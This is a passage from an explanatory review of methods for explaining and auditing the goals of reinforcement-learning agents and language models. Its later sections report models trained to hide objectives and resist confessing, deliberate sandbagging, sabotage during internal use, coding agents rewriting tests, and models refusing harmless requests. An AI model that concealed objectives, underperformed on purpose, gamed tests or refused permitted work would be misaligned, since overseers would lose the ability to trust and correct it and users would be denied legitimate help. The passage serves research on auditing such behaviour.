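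Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, start from what a Q-value leaves out. In their example, an agent moves up or down, then up or down again, to reach one of four endings. The first move earns no reward. The top and bottom endings give a reward of 2 and the two middle endings give 1, with no discounting.

| First step | Best second step | Ending the agent expects | Q-value of the first step |
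|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Top | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Down | Down | Bottom | 0 + 2 = 2 |

Someone who sees only the value 2 cannot tell which ending the agent expects. Splitting the reward into components would not help if both endings give the same kind of reward. Yau and colleagues conclude from this example that if a task has more than one optimal policy, no method can be guaranteed to recover the expected future from the values after training. This rules out, for instance, a program that predicts an agent's future from the behaviour of earlier agents with similar Q-values.

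The result applies to values on their own. A developer who has all the Q-values and knows where every action leads can follow the highest-valued action from state to state and find the outcome of each first step. But this simulation shows what the agent will do in the current environment, and the agent may have learned its values from different experience, for example before someone moved the coin.

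### Learning a map of expected states

To keep the missing information, Yau and colleagues have the agent learn a second table, H, alongside its Q-values. They call it a belief map. H(s, a) is a list with one entry for every state-action pair in the environment. Each entry is the discounted number of times the agent expects to take that action in that state, starting with the present step. The update has the same form as Q-learning:

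H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[ 1(s, a) + γH(s′, a*) − H(s, a) ]

Here 1(s, a) is a list with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else, and a* is the action with the highest Q-value in the new state s′.

Take the five-cell corridor with the coin on cell 4 and γ at 0.9. After training, the list for stepping right from cell 1 has three entries above zero: 1 for that step, 0.9 for stepping right from cell 2, and 0.81 for stepping right from cell 3. Only the last of these steps earns a reward, which is 10. If we multiply each entry by the reward for that step and add the results, we get 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, the Q-value. The two tables are consistent if this works for every state and action:

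H(s, a) · R = Q(s, a)

R is the list of rewards for all state-action pairs, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Yau and colleagues prove that if both tables start at zero, the equation still holds after every update. It holds at the start because both sides are zero, and each update changes both sides by the same amount. With α at 0.5, the first step onto the coin raises that step's own entry in H from 0 to 0.5 and its Q-value from 0 to 5.

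### Would the map show the far wall?

A belief map could reveal a proxy goal that a reward bar does not show. This is an inference from the method of Yau and colleagues, who did not test it. Suppose a network learns the map for the corridor agent that tracks the right-hand end, and the map records only the agent's cell and action. Someone then moves the coin to cell 0. The reward bar for stepping right from cell 1 does not change, but the map shows a path to cell 4, where there is no coin. A user who saw that path would probably say that the agent is heading for the far wall.

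The developer could also multiply the map by the rewards in the changed corridor:

| First step from cell 1 | Q-value | H · R, coin on cell 4 | H · R, coin on cell 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Left | 6.56 | 6.56 | 10 |

Subtracting the last column from the Q-values gives the gaps between predicted and actual reward without running the agent, but someone still has to think of moving the coin.

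This would require a network, because a table that included the coin's position would contain only zeros for corridors the agent had never visited. A network starts from random weights, so the consistency theorem does not apply. It also learns from the same training corridors as the Q-values, and might learn that the agent always ends up on cell 4 even if the agent would follow the coin. The map would then make a sound agent look faulty. Yau and colleagues warn that attributing the wrong intention to an agent could lead people to make unnecessary or harmful corrections.

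The choice of entries also matters. For large problems, Yau and colleagues suggest replacing states with concepts that people understand, so that an explanation of a chess move could refer to a knight that will later be pinned. In the corridor, an entry called "coin collected" would have the same weakness as the coin bar, because the agent only ever collected the coin at the right-hand end. An entry for a place avoids this problem.

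Yau and colleagues' maps include everything the agent expects to pass through, although they describe the maps as showing intended outcomes. In the corridor, the step from cell 1 has a larger entry than the step onto the coin because it comes sooner. The map does not distinguish ends from means or side effects. Distinguishing them requires a further test, such as Ward and colleagues' test of whether the agent would still act if the outcome were guaranteed.

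The paper's most useful example is a blackjack agent that learned from a small, fixed set of past games and stopped taking cards too early. Its map showed that it overestimated its chance of going over 21 if it took another card. A low Q-value for taking a card would have predicted the same cautious play but would not have shown the mistaken expectation behind it. In a taxi game, the maps for the best two actions showed different routes that were about equally good, with Q-values of 7.71 and 7.08. Yau and colleagues interpreted these maps themselves and did not test whether other people could use them. They also say the method works best on small problems that are easy to draw.

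Other methods show when the agent expects something to happen. In *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) train an agent to predict each of its next several rewards separately. For the corridor agent, the explanation would change from "it expects the coin reward" to "it expects the coin reward in three steps", which is just as wrong after the coin has moved. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* can also predict events, so a developer who already suspected the wall could ask when the agent expects to reach it.

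### The Pong agent that watched its opponent

In the video game Pong, two players move paddles up and down and score by getting a ball past each other. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that agents could play it well while largely ignoring the ball. The computer-controlled opponent follows the ball with a small delay, so its paddle is nearly always level with it. In a sample of 100,000 frames, the correlation between their vertical positions was 99.6%.

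The researchers found this shortcut with an agent designed for inspection, called a successive concept bottleneck agent or SCoBot. It chooses an action in three stages:

1. An extractor lists the objects on the screen with properties such as position, size and colour.
2. Functions chosen by people calculate relations between the objects, such as the vertical distance between the ball and a paddle.
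3. A decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no tests, selects an action from these relations.

It is called a bottleneck because the tree receives only the named concepts. The researchers first train a small neural network to choose actions from the concepts, then convert this network into the tree. To explain a move, a person follows the tests that led to it. In Pong, these tests compared the agent's paddle with the opponent's paddle, not with the ball. The researchers suspect that the opponent's paddle was a more reliable cue because the ball flickers.

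They then made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The SCoBot's score fell to about the level of random play, and so did the scores of ordinary deep networks trained on the same game. Importance maps, also called saliency maps, had not revealed this weakness in the deep networks, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as most people would expect for an agent that plays properly. The maps correctly marked the opponent's paddle as important, but they did not show that the agent was using it to locate the ball.

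To correct the SCoBot, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the agent. A score in Pong is the agent's points minus the opponent's, and a game ends when either side reaches 21.

| Agent | Score in ordinary Pong | With the opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network | 16.4 | About the level of random play |
| SCoBot that can use the opponent's position | 17.2 | About the level of random play |
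| SCoBot without the opponent's position | 17.5 | Still plays well |
| Random play | −20.7 | |

The two SCoBots' ordinary scores are too close to reveal the shortcut. The corrected agent also lacked some other concepts, such as colour, so the comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of the opponent's position. Those other concepts are unlikely to explain such a large difference, though. In another version, the researchers left the opponent in place and added a reward for staying level with the ball. They report that this agent did not rely on the opponent either.

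Delfosse and colleagues call the shortcut a case of goal misalignment, and *HackAtari* (2024), which introduced a set of modified Atari games for tests of this kind, calls it goal misgeneralization. The evidence does not quite establish goal misgeneralization, because an agent that misgeneralizes a goal remains skilful, and these agents could no longer return the ball. They may have been trying to return it all along, using the opponent's paddle to locate it, in which case hiding the opponent caused a capability failure. A better test would make the opponent stand still after hitting the ball and record where the agent moves. An agent that skilfully lined up with the motionless opponent would be pursuing a proxy goal.

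A reward-based explanation would probably have misled people in either case. The explanation "It moved up because it expects to win the point" fits every good move and would lead a user to think the agent could manage without seeing its opponent.

### What a concept bottleneck can expose

A decision tree can reveal a shortcut before anyone changes the game. In the corridor, a developer could read whether the tree tests the distance to the coin or to the right-hand end. But the tree is a copy of a trained network, and in training these two distances are always equal. The converted tree could therefore test the distance to the coin even if the network had used the right-hand end. It would correctly explain an agent that runs the tree, but might not explain the original network. In Pong, the ball and the opponent were not always exactly level, so the training games contained at least some evidence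 about which one the network used.

A tree also describes only an agent built this way. Delfosse and colleagues could not read the shortcut in their deep networks. They found it in the SCoBot, guessed that the deep networks shared it, and tested this by hiding the opponent. If the chosen concepts had not included the opponent, the SCoBot could not have learned the shortcut, and they might never have suspected it in the deep networks.

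The concepts also have to suit the game. The researchers' concepts do not cover maze walls, for example, so they would need others for a game like Ms. Pac-Man. They obtained nearly perfect descriptions of the objects from the game's memory. When they added errors to these descriptions, agents that kept the neural network instead of the tree still learned well in all but one of nine games.

In some games, the reward is misspecified. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but agents can earn more by staying at the bottom and punching monkeys. Reward bars for monkeys and for the joey would reveal this problem. The researchers corrected it with an extra reward for approaching the joey. In a skiing game, they first added a reward to guide the agent between pairs of flags, but the agent learned to stop between them, so they had to add a reward for speed.

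Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested whether such dependence on incidental details is common. They altered 15 Atari games, mostly to make them easier, for instance by stopping all the cars on a road the player has to cross. About 130 people practised on the original games and then played both versions. They did better on the altered version of 13 games. Most deep agents did much worse on the altered games, and even the most robust type lost over half its performance on 10 of them. SCoBots lost less than 30% on nine games but did badly on several others.

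This is strong evidence that a high training score can depend on details that people would consider irrelevant. It is weaker evidence about goals, because a lower score does not show what the agent was trying to do. Blüml and colleagues argue that altering the environment is the only way to expose a deep agent's shortcuts explicitly. Researchers who study the insides of networks also test what an agent depends on by altering the network's activity.

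### A maze network with more than one goal

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in a maze, which has 3.5 million weights. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top right five-by-five region.

The researchers first looked for patterns in its behaviour. They collected about 5,000 mazes with the cheese outside the usual region and a "decision square", where the path to the cheese separates from the path to the top right corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances helped to predict whether it would do so in a particular maze:

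- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The agent was less likely to go for the cheese when any of these three measures was larger. A statistical model using all three predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the agent would reach the cheese. Straight-line distance made a difference even among mazes with the same number of steps to the cheese. That distance should not matter to an agent that was only trying to reach the cheese quickly, so the researchers suggest that seeing cheese nearby activates the goal of getting it.

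A conditional explanation, for example that the agent heads for the top right unless the cheese is close, would be better than "it wants the cheese" or "it wants the corner". Neither of those is a good explanation of this agent, though the first is right in about five of every seven of these mazes. The conditional explanation is still incomplete, because the model with three distances was wrong in more than one maze in six, and in some mazes the agent reached neither the cheese nor the corner.

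### Finding and moving the cheese signal

Mini and colleagues then searched for the goal inside the network. About halfway through, the network represents the maze in 128 channels. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. The researchers looked at pictures of the channels and found 11 that were active where the cheese was.

To test what these channels do, the researchers replaced the numbers in them with numbers from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely action at the decision square in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the agent mainly by carrying information about where the cheese is, though the 11% suggests they also carry some other information.

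A second measure, the average change in the agent's action probabilities over all the squares of 30 mazes, gave a weaker result. The change was 1.26% with numbers from mazes with cheese in random places and 0.88% with numbers from mazes with cheese in the same place. Both figures may be small partly because most squares are not decision squares.

The researchers could also redirect the agent by hand. They set one of the 32,768 numbers at this point in the network to a large positive value, and the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this, they took the probability of each correct step on the direct path to the chosen square and calculated the geometric mean:

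P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

In 13 by 13 mazes with no cheese, the probability of taking each correct step toward the target, averaged over all possible targets, was 0.647 when the researchers edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.647 per step, an agent completes a ten-step path without a detour only about 1% of the time. Targets far from the path to the top right corner were harder to reach. Placing real cheese on the target worked better than either edit, so the network must also track cheese in ways the researchers did not find.

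They also calculated a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activity without cheese from its activity with cheese. Subtracting this vector while the agent was in a maze made it much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding the vector did not make it more likely. Adding a vector for the top right corner attracted the agent to that corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. When the researchers subtracted the cheese vector and added the corner vector at the same time, both effects occurred.

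It is less clear that the 11 channels represent a goal. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the maze. The channels may therefore pass the cheese's location to the rest of the network, while another part produces the tendency to approach it. Editing the channels would redirect the agent whether they represent a goal or only a location. A test could use a network that avoids cheese. If editing the same kind of channel drove that agent away from the edited location, the channel would represent a position and not a goal.

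A developer still learns more from the experiments than from a reward bar. They show that the position of the cheese affects this agent's choices, so its visits to the cheese are not mere accidents on the way to the corner. The corner vector is evidence of a separate influence that was not part of the reward function.

Brown and Young provide behavioural evidence of how an agent can acquire several goals. When agents trained on two goal objects in sequence and the objects shared a feature, such as shape, the agents valued that feature more strongly. They valued the second object's new feature much less than they would have without the overlap. Reversing the order of training could therefore change an agent's final preferences considerably. Agents that had trained on a greater variety of features also pursued more kinds of object. Brown and Young did not look inside the networks to find out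 how they store such preferences.

### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

More recent work looks for an agent's plans, which could reveal its goal by showing where it intends to end up. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game without a built-in model of the environment or a built-in planning procedure.

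The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the agent's future from its network activity. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if it ever did. Another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes predicted both much better than similar probes given only the board. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and these routes became more accurate when the agent was given extra time before its first move.

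To check that the agent uses these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long route. They then edited the network's activity to represent "never" along the short route and to point towards the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route.

| Plan edited | First layer | Second layer | Third layer | Random edits |
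|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% | 28–34% |
| The route of a box | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% | 4–32% |

These results are much stronger than those from the maze network, because the edits controlled the agent's route through a whole level and not just its tendency to head for one place. But the researchers chose the two concepts in advance, so they could have missed a plan that used other concepts. They also found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man. It is still unknown whether agents in general learn to plan.

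In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) showed that a developer can read a similar Sokoban agent's plan without probes, because particular channels in its network directly represent moves in particular directions. When the researchers erased the memory of these channels at each step, the share of levels the agent solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the memory of the other channels, which are fewer, reduced it by 10.5%. Editing the channels for box movements produced a chosen alternative action 86.3% of the time, slightly more often than edits based on probes.

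They also worked out much of how the network builds a plan. It extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, a few squares at a time. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative activity spreads back along the path and erases it. If two paths compete for the same box, the one with stronger activity suppresses the other. The researchers describe the agent as a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal search.

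This agent allows an unusually clear comparison between a reward and the process that produces an action. A short path usually wins because its two ends meet sooner. Sokoban also penalizes each step by 0.1, which could seem to explain why the agent prefers short routes, but the activity that represents a path does not weaken as the path gets longer. Taufeeque and colleagues used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer of two routes. They think the critic does estimate the total step penalty, probably by counting the squares in the plan. If so, a reward bar for step penalties could be accurate and still not explain how the agent chose its route.

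The researchers point out that the difference is harmless in ordinary levels, and neither Sokoban study examined an agent known to have a proxy goal. But the method could be useful for studying such an agent. If the corridor agent planned in this way, a developer could move the coin to cell 0 and see a planned path to cell 4 before the agent took a step. If the developer then erased the path and the agent turned back, this would be good evidence that the path had guided it.

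Sokoban is a favourable case for interpretation because the network's channels have the same layout as the board and the goals are places on the board. Even so, Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels. Language models have no such layout, but researchers have begun to apply similar methods to them. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses probes to look inside a language model that navigates a simple environment for a map of its surroundings and a plan. This method does not assume what reward the model pursues.

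## Evidence from language models

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models. A model first learns to predict text and to imitate good answers. It then writes answers of its own, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, distinguish three sources for the score. It can come from a reward model trained on people's comparisons of answers, from another language model acting as a judge, or from an automatic check, such as a set of tests for a computer program. With a reward model, training usually aims to maximize:

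E[ r(x, y) ] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r(x, y) is the score for answer y to prompt x, π is the model being trained, and π₀ is the starting model. KL measures how much the two models' answers differ, and β sets the weight of this penalty.

The score is the specified reward. Like collecting a coin at the right-hand end of a CoinRun level, a high score in training doesn't show which goal the model learned. It may have learned to help people, to please the scorer, or to follow some habit that accompanied both. The score is also often a poor measure of what the developers want, so reward misspecification and goal misgeneralization are harder to separate here than in CoinRun. Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralization among the concepts "synonymous or closely related" to reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the developers wanted. The difference between misspecification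 and misgeneralization matters because an explanation that cites the reward is right if the model exploits a flaw in that reward but wrong if it pursues a proxy goal.

### Explaining an answer by its score

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, explain an unsatisfactory answer by finding the human comparisons that led to it. They reason as follows:

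1. The model gave this answer, so the reward model must score it highly.
2. It is therefore enough to explain the high score.
3. The score is high because the answer has features that people preferred in certain training comparisons.

The features are the numbers in the reward model's last layer before the score. For each comparison, the method subtracts the rejected answer's features from the preferred answer's. It then adds comparisons, nearest first, until a weighted average of these differences matches the features of the answer being explained as closely as the data allow. Suppose two comparisons with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give an exact match, and their preferred answers scored 4 and 2 points higher than the rejected ones. The explained answer's score is then 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.4, and most of it comes from the first comparison.

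The first step assumes that the reward accounts for the behaviour. The penalty in the training objective shows one way it can fail. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give the known formula for the best possible model under that objective:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β )

Suppose the starting model gives a vague answer 90% of the time and a precise one 10% of the time. The reward model scores the vague answer 1 and the precise one 2, and β is 1. After perfect training, the model still gives the vague answer 77% of the time. The vague answer remains common because the starting model gave it so often, even though the reward model scores it lower.

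A model can also give a low-scoring answer by chance, because developers usually let it choose its words partly at random. On prompts unlike those in training, it may follow a proxy and give answers that the reward model would score badly. A developer who has the reward model can check the first step by scoring the answer and several alternative answers to the same prompt. The alternatives are needed because the comparisons determine only differences in score between answers to one prompt.

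Liu and colleagues also make the weaker, more defensible claim that a high score makes an answer more likely, so the comparisons behind the score contribute to the answer indirectly. To test their explanations, they made the reward model unlearn the comparisons they had identified, then trained the language model further on the prompts that had produced unsatisfactory answers. The new answers beat the old ones in 69% to 81% of cases, depending on the model, the training method and the judge. They take this as evidence that the explanations are faithful, but further training on those prompts might have improved the answers anyway. Repeating the test with the same number of randomly chosen comparisons would show how much the explanations contributed.

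Bhalla and colleagues look for the components of the reward in the preference data before training. If the concepts that distinguish preferred from rejected answers are independent, the formula above splits into a sum:

log π(y | x) = log π₀(y | x) + Σ (1/β) log c_i(x, y) + a term that depends only on x

Each c_i is the score of a classifier for one concept, such as formality. This method resembles reward decomposition, except that a program proposes the concepts. The program uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a small number of active features, many of which people can name. The concepts can therefore include things the designer never meant to reward. For example, the researchers found that training on a widely used preference dataset made a model easier to trick into ignoring its safeguards.

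They also made an 8-billion-parameter model show traits such as overconfidence by altering the data for only 5% of the prompts in each of two training stages. One remedy was to add an instruction asking for the trait during training and remove it afterwards. The model then showed the trait less, although the preferred answers were the same. What a model learns from a set of preferences therefore depends on the context in which it sees them, so even a complete list of the rewarded concepts gives only hypotheses about the trained model.

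### Recovering a reward from a trained model

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) began a line of work that applies inverse reinforcement learning to trained language models, using the models' answers as the observed behaviour. They trained small models to write less toxic text, with a toxicity classifier as the reward, then fitted a new reward function that scores non-toxic text above toxic text. Later studies compare a model's answers before and after its reward training.

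| Study | Size of models (parameters) | What training rewarded | Main measure of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joselowitz and colleagues | 70 and 410 million | Low toxicity | 84% and 89% of sentences classified correctly |
| Patel and colleagues | 135 to 410 million | Low toxicity | F1 score of 0.75 to 0.80 for the new method |
| Bou and colleagues | 70 million to 8 billion | Low toxicity or helpfulness | About 73% of helpfulness pairs ranked correctly |
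| Beigi and colleagues | Mainly 7 billion | One of five reward models | Rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 with the training reward |

The measures in the last column aren't equivalent. Joselowitz and colleagues compared their recovered rewards with toxicity labels, and these rewards agreed with the labels slightly better than the training reward did. That would be good for a toxicity filter, but a faithful copy of the training reward should also contain its mistakes.

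In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) measure both things. Their method gives extra weight to failures, the pairs of answers that the recovered reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. Normally, the trained model's answer must score at least 0.8 higher than the other answer, so a lead of 0.5 counts as an error of 0.3. The method uses a larger margin for failures. With a margin of 1.2, the same lead would count as an error of 0.7 and influence the fit more.

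Some versions identify failures from the recovered reward's scores, and others use toxicity labels. The table shows results for the versions based on maximum-entropy IRL. The F1 score measures classification performance. The distance measures how far the recovered reward is from the training reward, ignoring differences in units.

| Method | F1 score (higher is better) | Distance from the training reward (lower is better) |
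|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Failures found from its own scores | 0.802 | 0.822 |
| Failures found from toxicity labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |

The best classifier is the furthest from the training reward, although the paper's discussion says it is the closest. Patel and colleagues prove that the extra constraints shrink the set of possible rewards, but not that the true reward stays in the set. If the trained model's answer were the more toxic of the two, requiring a larger margin in its favour would exclude the true reward.

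Researchers can also report this ambiguity. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) inferred a probability distribution over rewards and updated it in five rounds of evidence. They trained new models on the average reward after each round. Models trained on the first round's reward avoided toxic words by repeating themselves, losing the topic or breaking off abruptly. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did.

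The distribution narrowed with each round, which Bou and colleagues interpret as a decrease in ambiguity. But it would usually narrow with more data even if the true objective were not among the candidates, much as observing the faulty corridor agent for longer only strengthened the wrong conclusion. They also report a correlation of 0.989 between uncertainty about an answer's reward and its distance from the training data. Much of this correlation follows from the mathematics, because the variance of a weighted sum grows with the size of the features. In a more useful test, they added irrelevant keywords to prompts, and the uncertainty rose as it should.

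Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, recover a reward and then look for the features behind reward hacking. Rearranging the formula for the best possible model gives:

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + a term that depends only on x

Suppose training raises the probability of one answer from 10% to 40% and lowers that of another from 20% to 10%. The first answer's reward must then exceed the second's by β × log(4 / 0.5), or about 2.1β. Applying this to every possible answer is impractical, so the researchers train a network to pick out the trained model's answer from a set of five, with the other four coming from the starting model. The network's score for an answer serves as the recovered reward.

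This reward describes only what training changed. If the starting model already had a tendency and training didn't change it, answers that show the tendency get no more reward than other answers. To explain the tendency, a developer would have to look at the model's earlier training.

The recovery worked well on its own terms. When the researchers trained new models on the recovered rewards, a language model acting as judge preferred the new models' answers to the originals' in 46% to 49% of cases, where 50% would mean that it had no preference. They then split the recovered reward into features with a sparse autoencoder and compared each feature's contribution on hacked answers with its usual contribution:

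H = (average on hacked answers − overall average) / standard deviation

If a feature usually adds 0.5 to the reward, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and adds 1.1 on hacked answers, H is 3. The method flags features with an H above 2. For models that wrote overlong answers, it flagged 22 features in four groups (elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding). Across three kinds of hacking, the combined contribution of the flagged features ranked a hacked answer above an ordinary one 86% to 91% of the time, compared with 68% to 72% for the original reward.

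The researchers also penalized the flagged features and retrained the models. In models that were too cautious, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while the models still refused about 90% of harmful ones. This suggests that the flagged features contributed to the excessive caution. The method needs 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacked answers, so someone has to notice the problem first.

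All four studies measured success against a known training reward. None tested whether IRL can identify an unintended goal that differs from the reward, and Patel and colleagues list misgeneralization among the failures their method does not yet cover explicitly. The results suggest that these models had learned something close to their rewards, at least on prompts like those tested. They don't show what IRL would have found in the model described earlier that learned to act as "Alice". IRL would probably have inferred a reward for correct answers from that model's answers to questions labelled A, but such a reward doesn't explain its answers to questions labelled B.

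### Audits of models with a planted objective

To test methods for identifying a learned goal, researchers need a model whose goal they already know. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model that exploited flaws in reward models and concealed that it did so. Four teams investigated it without knowing what it had been trained to do, and three found the objective.

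Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model with 70 billion parameters in three stages:

1. They trained it on synthetic documents describing about 50 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for answers that end with a film recommendation.
2. They generated several answers to each prompt, scored them by how many relevant biases they exploited, and trained the model to prefer high-scoring answers. They kept five of the biases out of this stage.
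3. They trained it to resist questions about its objective.

Marks and colleagues had some success with indirect questioning. When their model continued a third-person description of the assistant's strange behaviour, 11.4% of samples revealed information about the biases. When it wrote the user's next message, 1.2% did. In the replication, both methods almost always failed after the third stage.

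The researchers then looked inside the network and found a sparse-autoencoder feature that was active when the model exploited several different biases, for instance when it added needless decimal places or urged the user to vote. The same feature was active on the synthetic documents about reward models. This suggests that the network associates these behaviours with the documents, but the researchers did not alter the feature to see whether the behaviours changed. They also did not run an auditing game, so they are unsure whether an auditor would have discovered the objective from this feature.

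Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compare auditing methods on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a bias towards Russia's interests or a habit of giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. Half of the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it and half from conversations demonstrating it. They then trained all the models not to confess to it.

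The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses per investigation. An investigation succeeded if any of the ten was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuations of varied raw text | 58.0% |
| Varied simulated user messages | 53.2% |
| Varied opening words forced on the model's answer | 51.6% |
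| Reports from an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the network's activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a second language model to produce varied inputs, and they did no better than ordinary chat when the auditor had to write the inputs itself. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the audited model. The average success rate across tools was highest, at 51.3%, for models that learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. It was lowest, at 22.2%, for models that learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training.

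When a tool helped, it was often by helping the auditor find the right situation to test. Ordinary chat rarely exposed the models that favoured Anthropic's researchers, because they behaved normally with everyone else. When made to write the user's part, some of these models invented users who worked at Anthropic. This suggested a test, similar to moving the coin in CoinRun, in which the auditor compared how the models treated people from different companies. The auditor found the favouritism in 29 of 32 investigations.

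The auditor sometimes had evidence of a behaviour but did not explain it correctly. One group of models became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The auditor had access to reports that described this directly, but it interpreted the enthusiasm as flattery and missed the pattern. Other models cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results into their code. The auditor saw internal features related to the format of such problems, but asked only general questions about code.

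These audits are a better test than recovering a known reward, because an auditor could not score well by guessing that the model wants to be helpful. But the models in *AuditBench* learned their behaviours by imitating documents and conversations, so they are not examples of models learning the wrong goal from a reward. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that planted behaviours may leave clearer traces in a network than behaviours that arise on their own.

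Other audits suggest that an audit's success depends on what the model hides. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors could not reliably identify which of five models deliberately underperformed on tests. Anthropic has since set up a blind game with three models trained to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data. The models do this during internal use but generally not elsewhere, so an audit that doesn't resemble internal use could easily miss the sabotage.

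### Asking the model about itself

Unlike the CoinRun agent, a language model can answer questions about its own behaviour. In the replication of the auditing game, Sheshadri and colleagues asked the model why it had given a probability both as a percentage and as odds. Before it was trained not to confess, the model attributed this to a bias in the reward models used to train it. Afterwards, it called the odds "simply a way of expressing probabilities that I find helpful".

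The second explanation sounds more natural, but it hides the objective the researchers had planted. Before this stage of training, automated questioning easily got the model to confess that objective, but afterwards it almost never did. It failed even when the questioner knew the objective or could choose the opening words of the model's reply. The model kept exploiting the biases at about the same rate, so training had changed its reports much more than its behaviour.

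The earlier confessions are weaker evidence of self-knowledge than they seem. The model had read documents about these biases and cited the supposed research in them, so it may have repeated what it had read about reward models without examining its own reasons. Models in *AuditBench* that learned from demonstrations are more informative, since nobody had given them a description of the behaviour. Before the training against confessing, both these models and those that learned from documents sometimes admitted their behaviour when asked. After that training, the models that learned from documents confessed more readily.

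When Sheshadri and colleagues altered language models' internal activity to make them more honest, the models often reported faults they did not have. The auditor investigated these false reports and did worse than with no tool.

### When the reward is the better explanation

A model that games its scoring presents the opposite problem from the CoinRun agent, because the specified reward explains its behaviour better than the intended objective does. If a reward model favours long answers and a language model learns to pad its replies, the explanation "it writes more because longer answers score higher" predicts the padding, while "it writes more to be thorough" does not. Wang and colleagues describe similar cases in which coding agents rewrite the tests meant to check their work.

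The features found by Beigi and colleagues support this view. Their models had learned to produce caveats, restatements and refusals that earned high reward without improving the answers. A developer who looked only for a hidden goal unrelated to the reward would have missed the cause in the reward itself.

Wang and colleagues point out that a flawed scorer may give the same score to a valid proof and a fabricated argument. We can then correctly explain either one by its score, but that explanation doesn't help us predict which the model will produce next.

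The replicated auditing-game model shows that a learned objective can come close to the reward without matching it. In the second stage, the researchers rewarded the model for exploiting 46 biases, but it also came to exploit more often the five they had left out. The reward can't fully explain this, because the model never received any for exploiting those five. A better explanation is that it had learned to do whatever reward models rate highly, according to its training documents.

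The researchers also trained a version to imitate high-scoring answers without showing it low-scoring ones for comparison, and its behaviour extended less well to the missing biases. Both versions learned from the same scoring rule, so explaining them by that rule would give the same explanation for both, although only one had learned something like a general aim of pleasing reward models.

If an ordinary model pads its answers, a developer could tell it that the scorer now deducts points for length. A model that pursues the score should then write less, like the network that switched levers after a few unrewarded pulls. If the model understands the new rule but keeps padding, length has become a proxy goal, and an explanation based on the score would wrongly predict shorter answers.
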